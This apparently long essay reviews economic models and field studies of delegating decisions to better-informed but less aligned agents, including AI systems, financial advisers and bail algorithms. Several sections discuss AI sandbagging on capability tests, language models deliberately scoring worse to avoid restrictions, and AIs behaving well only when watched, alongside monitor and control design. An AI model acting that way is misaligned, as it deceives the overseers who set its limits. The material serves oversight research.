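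Both an aligned AI and a hostile AI know the truth, but the aligned one reports it and the hostile one gives whatever report does the most harm. The hostile AI's figures must still add up to 40 per cent overall, or the hospital would notice.

Say the attribute splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. In the best case, everyone in the smaller group needs treatment, nobody else does, and the AI reports this, so the hospital gains 0.4 per patient. But given the same facts, a hostile AI could report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two thirds of the larger group do, which also adds up to 40 per cent of all patients. The hospital would then treat the larger group, none of whom need it, and lose 0.6 per patient.

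The hospital can limit the damage with an attribute that singles out a smaller group. If the group contains just under 20 per cent of patients, the AI can't get the rest treated, because it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment, which is more than 40 per cent of all patients. At worst, it can get the small group treated when none of them need it.

| What the hospital shows the AI | Worst case | Best case |
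|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| an attribute that singles out just under 20% | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| an attribute that singles out 40% | −0.6 | 0.4 |

Fudenberg and Liang weight the worst case by α and the best case by 1 − α, where α can stand for the probability that the AI is hostile. With the figures in the table, the hospital should show the 40 per cent attribute if α is below one third, the 20 per cent attribute if α is between one third and one half, and nothing if α is above one half.

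They prove that the middle option is useful only when between one third and two thirds of patients need treatment. Outside that range, the AI can mislead the hospital about only one of the two groups, so each patient whose treatment it can influence adds as much to the best case as to the worst. The hospital should therefore let the AI sort patients as finely as possible if α is below one half, and show it nothing if α is above one half. A hospital that sets a worst-case limit instead of using a weighted average might still choose something in between. If 30 per cent of patients need treatment and the hospital is willing to mistreat at most 10 per cent of all patients, it can show the AI attributes that single out no more than 10 per cent in total, as one group or several smaller ones.

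When the hospital already knows the success rate for several types of patient, it should become cautious about them one type at a time as α rises. Among types in the middle range, it should start with those where the share of patients needing treatment is furthest from 50 per cent. In one of Fudenberg and Liang's examples, 65 per cent of one type and 52 per cent of another need treatment. The hospital should restrict the AI's influence to 30 per cent of the first type once α passes 12.5 per cent, and to 4 per cent of the second type once α passes about 48 per cent (thresholds calculated from their formulas). When α reaches 50 per cent, it should stop using the AI for either type.

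The hospital may also know something about how revealing an attribute can be. Fudenberg and Liang find that if no more than a third of patients need treatment and α is in a middle range, the hospital should look for attributes that might prove that a patient needs treatment but can't prove the opposite. A hostile AI then can't fill the treated group entirely with patients who don't need treatment. If 20 per cent of patients need treatment, the hospital can benefit from the AI as long as α is below 62.5 per cent, so the AI can be worth using even if it is more likely to be hostile than helpful.

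These high thresholds depend on the stakes being equal. If a wrong treatment did 100 times as much harm as a right one did good, and few patients needed treatment, the limit on α would fall to 1 in 101, the same as in the example with a gain of 10 and a loss of 1,000.

Treating α as the probability of hostility is also generous to the AI, because the best case assumes that the attribute is as useful as possible. Suppose 30 per cent of patients need treatment and 30 per cent have the attribute, but the attribute is unrelated to the need for treatment. An honest AI then does not benefit the hospital, while a hostile one can claim that everyone with the attribute needs treatment and leave the hospital 0.12 worse off. Showing the attribute is therefore a mistake at any α above zero.

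### Capping an agent whose bias is uncertain

A principal who lets the agent decide can limit his choices instead of his information. When the board knew its manager's bias, the best cap on his budget was 1 − b. Bergemann and colleagues extend this to an AI system whose bias the principal knows only as a probability distribution. The best cap is then

1 − √(average bias² + variance of the bias).

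The state is again uniform between 0 and 1, and losses are squared. The AI knows the state and its own bias, and never wants less than the principal does. The formula also requires that no possible bias exceeds the cap. Under these conditions, Bergemann and colleagues prove that the principal can't do better by offering several sets of limits and letting the AI pick one. A more biased AI would pick looser limits, but she would want it to have tighter ones.

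The cap depends only on the sum under the square root, so an unpredictable bias tightens it in the same way as a large one. But the two no longer affect the principal's loss in the same way. The table, computed from the paper's formulas, compares an AI whose bias is known with one whose bias is equally likely to be 0.1 higher or 0.1 lower.

| Average bias | Best cap, bias certain | Loss | Best cap, bias uncertain | Loss | Cost of uncertainty |
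|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.0087 | 0.86 | 0.0154 | 0.0068 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.0293 | 0.78 | 0.0332 | 0.0039 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.0540 | 0.68 | 0.0549 | 0.0009 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.0747 | 0.59 | 0.0726 | −0.0021 |

If the AI could choose freely, the uncertainty would leave the principal 0.01 worse off in every row. With a cap, this loss shrinks as the average bias grows, and at an average bias of 0.4 the principal is better off with the less predictable AI. The cap limits the AI if its bias is 0.5, while an AI with a bias of 0.3 makes better use of the freedom it has. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that alignment and predictability are complements, meaning that improving one makes the other more valuable.

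They call a low variance "interpretability", but the table compares two different AI systems, so it doesn't show that a principal could be worse off for understanding her AI. If she had the system whose bias is either 0.3 or 0.5 and could find out which before setting the cap, her expected loss would fall from 0.0726 to 0.0687.

Whether she can set a cap also affects which AI she should choose. Bergemann and colleagues imagine training methods that lower the average bias but make the bias less predictable. In their example, a developer who will let the AI choose freely should pick a method with an average bias of about 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.11. One who will cap it should accept a standard deviation of 0.20 to lower the average bias to 0.28.

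Laussel and Long's voters don't know which way the politician leans, so they need a floor as well as a cap. On the same scale as before, with the average best policy at zero, the politician should be free to choose anything between −(ε − τ/2) and ε − τ/2. The width of this range is 2ε − τ. Laussel and Long draw two principles from this result:

- Greater uncertainty about the state of the world widens the range the politician should have.
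- Greater uncertainty about the politician's bias narrows it.

A politician may ask for an extreme policy because the situation is extreme or because he is. When politicians' views vary more, the second explanation is true more often, so voters should allow a narrower range of policies. If ε is 2 and τ is 1, voters' average loss in the model, measured in squared distance, is 1.33 if they decide themselves, 0.33 if they let the politician choose any policy, and 0.26 if they limit him to policies between −1.5 and 1.5. The exact limits depend on both distributions being uniform and on bias being less uncertain than the state. Laussel and Long also leave out elections as a check on politicians, which might justify allowing them a wider range.

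### Permissions that depend on test results

A principal may know less about an AI's abilities than the AI does. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published policies that make a model's release depend on its scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. Bergemann and colleagues ask how much an AI should be allowed to do after a given score if it can fail a test on purpose (known as sandbagging) but can't pass one that is beyond its abilities.

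In their model, capability is the largest action an AI can carry out. The principal knows how bias varies with capability but not how capable this AI is. In an invented example that fits the model, the AI is equally likely to be a weaker type with a bias of 0.1 or a stronger type with a bias of 0.4. If the principal could tell them apart, she would cap the weaker type's actions at 0.9 and the stronger type's at 0.6, for an average loss of 0.042. If she tested the AI's capability and gave the looser cap for a low score, the stronger type would fail the test on purpose. Both types would then get the 0.9 cap, and her average loss would be 0.055. She does better to ignore the score and cap both at 0.71, for an average loss of 0.047.

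If the weaker AI is the more biased one, the principal can use the test score to set the cap. The stronger AI earns the looser cap by passing a harder test that the weaker one can't pass. The principal's loss is 0.042, the same as if she knew which type she had. Bergemann and colleagues prove that an AI's limits must never tighten as its score rises, or it will have a reason to underperform. Testing works as well as knowing the AI's type when more capable systems are less biased, but adds nothing when they are more biased. If bias first rises and then falls with capability, the principal should give the middle range a common cap and loosen it for systems that show they are more capable than that.

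The main practical difficulty is knowing how bias varies with capability. A principal who wrongly believes that more capable systems are better aligned will give the most freedom to the systems that misuse it most.

### A monitor who can tell

The principal may have help from a monitor who can see the agent's bias but can't do the agent's job. Bergemann and colleagues have in mind a weaker AI that reads a stronger one's written reasoning. The monitor has a bias of its own, so the principal has to decide how much power to give it. The monitor could approve or veto the stronger AI, limit what it may do, or set its rewards.

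Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1, and the stronger AI's bias is either 0.3 or zero. If the monitor sets the rewards, it can make the stronger AI do exactly what the monitor wants, so the principal always loses 0.1² = 0.01. With only a veto, the monitor approves the stronger AI in both cases, because it prefers even an AI with a bias of 0.3 to the fixed action that follows a veto. The principal should give the monitor only a veto if the chance that the stronger AI is biased is below about 9 per cent, let the monitor set limits if the chance is between 9 and 12 per cent, and let it set rewards if the chance is higher (computed from the paper's formulas).

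Bergemann and colleagues also design a list of reward schemes from which even a biased monitor will pick the one that makes the stronger AI do what the principal wants. The principal needs to know only how large the monitor's bias could be. If the monitor misreports the stronger AI's bias, the scheme sometimes leads the stronger AI to take an extreme action that the monitor would hate. This makes honest mistakes risky, since misjudging the bias by 0.05 would lead the stronger AI to take an extreme action one time in twenty.

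### Learning by trial

A principal could delegate repeatedly and learn from the results instead of estimating an agent's alignment, as Alice does in the simulations by Herrmann and colleagues. They treat her choice as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who tries several slot machines to find the one that pays best. Her learning algorithm works because delegating has a fixed expected payoff, which her average result approaches over many rounds. This method requires that Alice can survive her mistakes and that Bob keeps behaving in the same way.

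Relying on an agent's record is risky if a single error can't be undone. Suppose each decision by an agent has a 2 per cent chance of losing the principal 1,000, and otherwise gains her 10. She should not delegate to him, but she has a 36 per cent chance of seeing 50 good results in a row. Until the first loss, every decision gains her 10, so she will keep delegating if she judges him by his average results. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a loss is below 1 per cent, she would need to see 299 decisions without one. With this agent, a loss is almost certain to happen first, and if she can't recover from it, she will learn that he was dangerous too late to stop delegating.

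The principal could start with decisions where little is at stake. An investor might let an adviser manage 1,000 pounds before she trusts him with her savings. Suppose she thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that he is dishonest, and the gain and loss from trusting him with everything are again 10 and 1,000. If a dishonest adviser would reveal his dishonesty in 1 per cent of small transactions, 71 clean ones would bring the chance down to just under the limit of about 1 per cent. If he would reveal it in only one in a thousand, she would need 713. If he would behave perfectly until the sums were large enough to be worth stealing, every clean transaction would be equally likely from an honest adviser and a dishonest one, so the chance would stay at 2 per cent however many she saw.

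Bergemann and colleagues give two reasons why an AI can behave differently under test. First, it may recognise the test and expect its behaviour to affect how people treat it later. They cite experiments in which language models deliberately scored worse after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Second, an AI can come to behave this way without such reasoning. If developers retrain or remove every system they catch misbehaving, the misbehaving systems left will be those that misbehave only when nobody is likely to notice.

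The principal can try to make tests indistinguishable from the decisions she cares about. Fudenberg and Liang describe a proposal by Chen and colleagues (2024) to give an AI many tasks without revealing which are real. If the AI can't remember earlier tasks and the principal can run enough tests, a misaligned system must either behave well throughout or eventually reveal its misalignment. For a decision with very high stakes, the principal would have to convince the AI that the stakes in the tests were just as high.

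## What has been measured when a less aligned agent knows more?

A principal who can't test an agent safely may learn something from how other principals have fared. Ideally, researchers would assign some principals a well-informed agent with different values and others a less informed agent with closer values, then compare the results. Few people would let researchers choose who handles their house or savings, so most studies measure only part of this comparison. Some hold an agent's knowledge fixed and change his interests, which isolates the divergence loss. Others compare the results of two agents, which measures the effect of choosing one over the other, provided the recorded results cover everything the principal wants.

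### The same agent with different interests

Estate agents selling their own homes have the same knowledge as when they sell a client's, but a much larger stake in the price. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared the two kinds of sale. Their data covered 98,000 sales in suburban Chicago, including about 3,300 of agents' own homes, according to NBER's *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?* After controlling for location, characteristics and condition, they found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7 per cent more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer than clients' homes.

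The commission explains why an agent might hurry a client into selling. Sellers usually pay 6 per cent of the price, but their agent shares this with the buyer's agent and both agents' firms, and keeps about 1.5 per cent of the price. Suppose he could sell a client's house today for $300,000, or for 3.7 per cent more if he spent another ten days on it (the price is invented, and the rest follows from the study's figures). The client would keep about $10,400 of the extra $11,100, but the agent would keep only $167, so he may well prefer to sell today.

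Levitt and Syverson also found larger distortions where the agent had a larger information advantage over the client. A client who knows little about local prices can't tell when the agent is recommending a poor offer, so the agent's knowledge can increase the divergence loss.

Agents' own homes may be better in ways the data don't record, or agents may be more patient sellers. Han and Hong (2014) cite a 2005 study by Rutherford, Springer and Yavas that found the same pattern, but it is open to the same objection. The comparison also leaves out people who sell without an agent. A seller who would pay no commission on her own should hire an agent if he can get her at least 6.4 per cent more than she could get herself. She can't decide this from the 3.7 per cent figure, which is roughly how much more she could expect if her agent knew just as much but treated her house as his own.

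Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, used changes of president to isolate the effect of misalignment among officials who manage contracts for the US government. When the presidency passes to the other party, an official who agreed with the old president may disagree with the new one, but his skills and experience stay the same. Spenkuch and colleagues could therefore compare the same official's performance when aligned and when misaligned. Contracts had larger cost overruns and longer delays when the official in charge was misaligned. In the 2021 working paper, the increase in overruns was 8 per cent of the mean overrun, so if contracts ran 10 per cent over budget on average, a misaligned official's would run about 10.8 per cent over.

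The evidence suggests that the cause is morale, and that misaligned officials are less motivated to pursue their organisation's mission. In the model of the president and her minister, disagreement made the minister work harder, but he still wanted to choose the right policy. An official who has lost interest in the mission has less reason to do his job well. The study measures alignment by party, so it doesn't show what these officials wanted from any particular contract.

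The study compares officials with themselves, not with their possible replacements. It therefore doesn't show that a new administration would do better to replace such officials with loyal ones, who might be less competent. Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2019), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, measured the effect of competence on federal contracts for services and works. They used the deaths of certain kinds of employee as a source of changes in competence unrelated to the contracts. More competent offices had shorter delays, smaller overruns and fewer renegotiations.

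Replacing the official reduces overruns only if the new one's inexperience adds less than the 8 per cent that loyalty saves. The two studies can't show whether it does, because one follows individual officials and the other follows whole offices.

### Bad advice given in good faith

The investor worried that commission would lead her adviser to recommend funds he wouldn't otherwise choose for her. One way to test this is to look at how advisers invest their own money. An adviser who recommends expensive funds only for the commission would presumably not buy them himself.

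In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) compared how Canadian advisers invested their own money with how they advised their clients. The sample was 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients of two large firms between 1999 and 2013, according to CXO Advisory's *Ask for Advisor's Personal Investing Performance?*, which summarises a 2017 draft. Advisers typically invested just as they told their clients to. They traded often, bought what had recently done well, preferred expensive, actively managed funds and diversified too little. Their net returns were −3 per cent a year, similar to their clients'.

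That figure is evidently relative to a benchmark of similar risk. In the draft, advisers trailed such benchmarks by 0.68 per cent a year before fees, while clients beat them by 0.14 per cent. The figures come from different versions of the paper, but together they suggest that most of the loss came from fees.

Linnainmaa and colleagues found that advisers with expensive portfolios kept investing in the same way after they left the industry, when they no longer had clients. This suggests that they did not hold those portfolios just to make their recommendations more convincing.

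A client who asks her adviser whether he would buy a fund himself may get an honest "yes" and still lose money. Paying him a flat fee instead of commission would not correct his mistaken beliefs, so a client who blamed the whole loss on his interests would expect too much from a better contract.

In a 2015 draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves, although differences in belief explained most of the variation in what advisers earned from their clients. Self-interest and belief may also be harder to separate than the test suggests. Firms that sell expensive funds may prefer to hire people who believe in those funds, and people who sell a product for years may come to believe in it. If so, changing one adviser's pay would do little, but changing how the whole industry pays its advisers might eventually change what they believe.

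### What the client would have bought otherwise

Even poor advice may be better than none. Chalmers and Reuter (2020), in *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?*, examined this question with data from a retirement plan for employees of Oregon's public universities. Before November 2007, new members could choose between a provider whose brokers recommended funds in person and a provider that left them to pick funds from a menu. The universities then closed the broker provider to new members and added a different provider.

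The two providers without brokers had different defaults for members who made no choice. The older one put their money in a money market fund, which holds safe short-term debt and no shares. The new one put it in a target-date fund, which holds a mix of shares and bonds suited to the member's age.

Members who chose brokers tended to be younger, less well paid and less educated than those who didn't, and were less likely to work in economics departments or business schools. Because these differences could distort a direct comparison, Chalmers and Reuter used members' characteristics to predict how likely each was to want a broker. Among the quarter with the highest predicted demand, 39.2 per cent had chosen the broker provider when they could, compared with 14.8 per cent of the lowest quarter. After the change, 47.5 per cent of new members in the highest quarter put their money in a target-date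 fund, compared with 28.7 per cent in the lowest. Many people who would have used a broker evidently took the target-date fund instead.

The brokers' clients earned significantly less after fees than they would have earned in target-date funds for people their age, and less relative to the risk they took. Chalmers and Reuter had also found, in the 2012 version of the paper, that clients put more money into funds that paid brokers higher fees. They concluded that few, if any, of the members most likely to want a broker would have been worse off if the change had come earlier.

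The brokers look more useful if the alternative is a money market fund. Among members who were likely to choose a broker before the change, Chalmers and Reuter compared those who did with similar members who did not. The broker clients' portfolios had a beta 0.20 higher, so when the stock market rose or fell by 10 per cent, their portfolios tended to move by 2 percentage points more. If shares earn 5 percentage points a year more than safe assets (an assumed figure), the extra exposure adds 1 percentage point a year to returns on average. For a client who doesn't mind the extra risk, the broker would then be worth having if his fees and choice of funds cost less than that. Chalmers and Reuter say only that brokers could add value in this case, not that clients came out ahead, and they note that the extra market risk came with higher commissions and lower risk-adjusted returns.

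The brokers have the same conflict of interest in both comparisons, but clients would do better without them in one than in the other. Even a regulator who knew exactly how much conflicted advice costs clients would need to know what they would buy instead before deciding whether to ban it.

This is one of the few field studies that compares a conflicted agent directly with the alternative, but the comparison has limits. Nobody assigned members to brokers at random. The data end in December 2009, so they cover only about two years for members who joined after the change, mostly during a financial crisis. A member who takes a target-date fund also isn't really deciding alone, because a professional has chosen the mix of assets, so the finding is better evidence for a well-designed default than for letting people choose on their own.

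In a later review of research on financial advice, Reuter and a co-author noted that people who know little about finance are the most likely to gain from advice, possibly even conflicted advice. They are also the least likely to notice misconduct.

### A better predictor with a narrower goal

After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. Under state law, the judge must consider whether the defendant will come back to court. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and three others published a study of whether an algorithm could decide better. They trained it on past cases to predict failures to appear from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. A judge sees much more than this. The algorithm is the less aligned agent because it is designed around just one goal, while a judge may also care about violence,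 racial equality or the effect of jail on the defendant's family.

The first difficulty was that nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge may have jailed one man because he was drunk in court and released another with an identical record. An algorithm given only the records would rate both men as equally risky, and a simulation based on released defendants would overstate the algorithm's performance.

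To get around this, the study used the fact that some judges are stricter than others and that cases are assigned to them more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. Researchers know how the 90 behaved after release, so they can remove the ten that the algorithm considers riskiest and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released. Both groups come from the same mix of defendants, and researchers don't have to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved. The algorithm chose better than the strict judges did.

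The best-known figures come from a broader simulation, which has to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar records. The algorithm could have reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without any increase in failures. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent. Mullainathan and a co-author later wrote that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones.

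The judges' extra information doesn't seem to have helped them. When the researchers trained a second algorithm to imitate the judges' decisions from the same records, it did better than the judges. Whatever the judges took from a defendant's manner or his lawyer's arguments apparently reduced their consistency more than it improved their accuracy.

Reducing missed court dates might still worsen something else a judge values. She might release a harmless man who often forgets appointments and jail a violent one who always turns up. An algorithm that ranked people by their risk of missing court would reverse both decisions, and the simulation would count this as an improvement because fewer court dates would be missed.

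The researchers tested this for the goals they could measure. When the algorithm chose whom to release by risk of failing to appear, every category of crime fell as well, including violent crime. The algorithm could also reduce racial disparities in jailing, and it kept most of its advantage when the researchers made it release the same share of each racial group.

These results make it hard to explain the judges' decisions as a sensible trade of more missed court dates for less violence. They resemble the selection model, where an agent with many options was useful to the investor as long as his values correlated positively with hers. People who miss court also tend to be arrested again, so an algorithm that predicts only missed court dates also reduces rearrests.

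But the tests don't cover goals missing from the records, such as keeping a parent with her children or sparing someone who looks likely to be innocent. If 150 of every 1,000 released defendants would miss court under the judges, the largest simulated gain would reduce that number by about 37. A principal who cares about those goals has to decide whether neglecting them would be worse than 37 missed court dates.

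How aligned the algorithm is also depends on who the principal is. If the principal is a legislature that wants defendants to come back to court, the algorithm may be closer to its values than a judge with wider concerns is. But for a judge considering handing over her own decisions, those wider concerns are part of her values and should get full weight.

Later work broadly supports the claim that algorithms can predict better than people, though how much better depends on the conditions. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which ordinary people predicted reoffending as well as an algorithm did. People again matched the algorithm under similar conditions, but algorithms were more accurate on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when people weren't told after each prediction whether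 they had been right, which is closer to how courts work. The study measured only accuracy, not the algorithms' goals.

Ashesh Rambachan used a method for detecting systematic mistakes in judges' predictions. According to The Jerusalem Post, his results suggest that replacing some judicial decisions with algorithms could improve outcomes for defendants.

### When judges can overrule the algorithm

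Courts have mostly used algorithms to advise judges, who remain free to disagree. The gains in the bail simulation were calculated as if the algorithm made the decisions, so they don't measure what happens when it only advises. Mullainathan and his co-author found that algorithms in criminal justice had often helped less than people expected, and that some had done harm.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang measured what judges add when they overrule a recommendation. Their data come from one American city and begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

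A judge may overrule the algorithm because she wants to release more or fewer people than it recommends, or because she thinks it is wrong about a particular defendant. Only a judge with the second reason claims to know something the algorithm doesn't. Angelova and colleagues separated the two reasons by comparing each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 70 of every 100 defendants and the algorithm would release 80, they compare her 70 with the 70 it rates safest. A judge who is simply stricter will then do exactly as well as the algorithm, and any remaining difference comes from how well she predicts misconduct.

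By this test, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of them chose no better than at random. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* also reports that the other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. If a court can tell which judges these are, it should let them overrule the algorithm and discourage the rest from doing so. If it can't, it needs more than the number of judges in each group to decide whether to allow overruling, because a few who prevent serious crimes might outweigh many who make small mistakes. The study measures predictions of misconduct, so a judge who overruled the algorithm out of mercy would look like a poor predictor.

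Judges also have interests of their own, so they aren't perfectly aligned with the public. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studies judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow a recommendation to jail a high-risk defendant. They returned to their usual decisions soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. An approaching election should have made no difference if judges had overruled the algorithm only because they had better information.

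A recommendation can also affect a judge's incentives. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. One explanation Albright offers is that the recommendation protects a judge from blame if a released defendant commits a crime. An algorithm may therefore change what a human decision-maker is trying to achieve, or at least what he fears, even when the principal keeps the human in charge.

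In medicine, too, it is hard to tell skill from preference. A doctor who prescribes many antibiotics may be bad at recognising bacterial infections, or may worry more than other doctors about leaving one untreated. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) combines machine predictions with a model of doctors' choices to estimate skill and preference separately, and finds large differences in diagnostic skill. A health service that mistook poor diagnosis for greater worry would try to change the doctor's priorities when he needed a better test.

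### Delegation in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs and choose who sees what, whereas in the field they have to infer what each side wanted and knew. Lai and Lim (2012), in *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, let an uninformed principal either delegate to an informed agent or keep the decision and hear his cheap-talk advice. Dessein's model predicts that she should delegate if the agent's bias is small enough.

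Lai and Lim used two games. In one, delegating left both players worse off than if the principal kept the decision, even if the agent's advice was worthless. Principals almost always kept the decision, and agents told the truth. In the other game, theory predicted that the agent's advice would be worthless, and both players did better under delegation than with worthless advice. Principals in that game delegated significantly more often than they asked for advice.

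So people respond to what they stand to gain from delegating, but the first game was an easy test because a principal could choose correctly without working out whether to believe the agent. People also seem to understand limits on authority. In the 2016 version of their experiment, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof let managers restrict a worker's choices, and managers set tighter restrictions when interests were less aligned, as theory predicts.

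In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening found that principals often kept authority even when they would have earned more by delegating it. In their experiment, a principal and an agent had to choose one of many projects. Either could make an effort to find out which projects paid well, and whoever had authority made the final choice.

Authority also changed how hard people worked. Those with authority put in more effort than their own earnings justified, and many of those without it put in less. A principal who keeps a decision for herself may therefore miss information because the agent never gathers it, as well as any he conceals. She will probably expect too much of him as an adviser if she judges by what he knew when he was in charge.

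Principals might keep authority because they misjudge the odds or dislike the risk of relying on someone else. Bartling, Fehr and Herz designed an experiment to rule out these explanations. Principals first made decisions about keeping or delegating control. They then put a price on lotteries that had the same payoffs and probabilities as each alternative but involved no control. A principal who cared only about money and was indifferent between keeping control and delegating it should have valued the two lotteries equally. The large majority of principals valued the right to decide for its own sake.

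This need not be a mistake for someone deciding about her own affairs. If the investor enjoys managing her savings, that enjoyment is part of her utility, and she may reasonably turn down an adviser who would earn her slightly more. It is harder to defend in a trustee or a minister, because the people they act for suffer from the worse decision and get none of the pleasure of making it.
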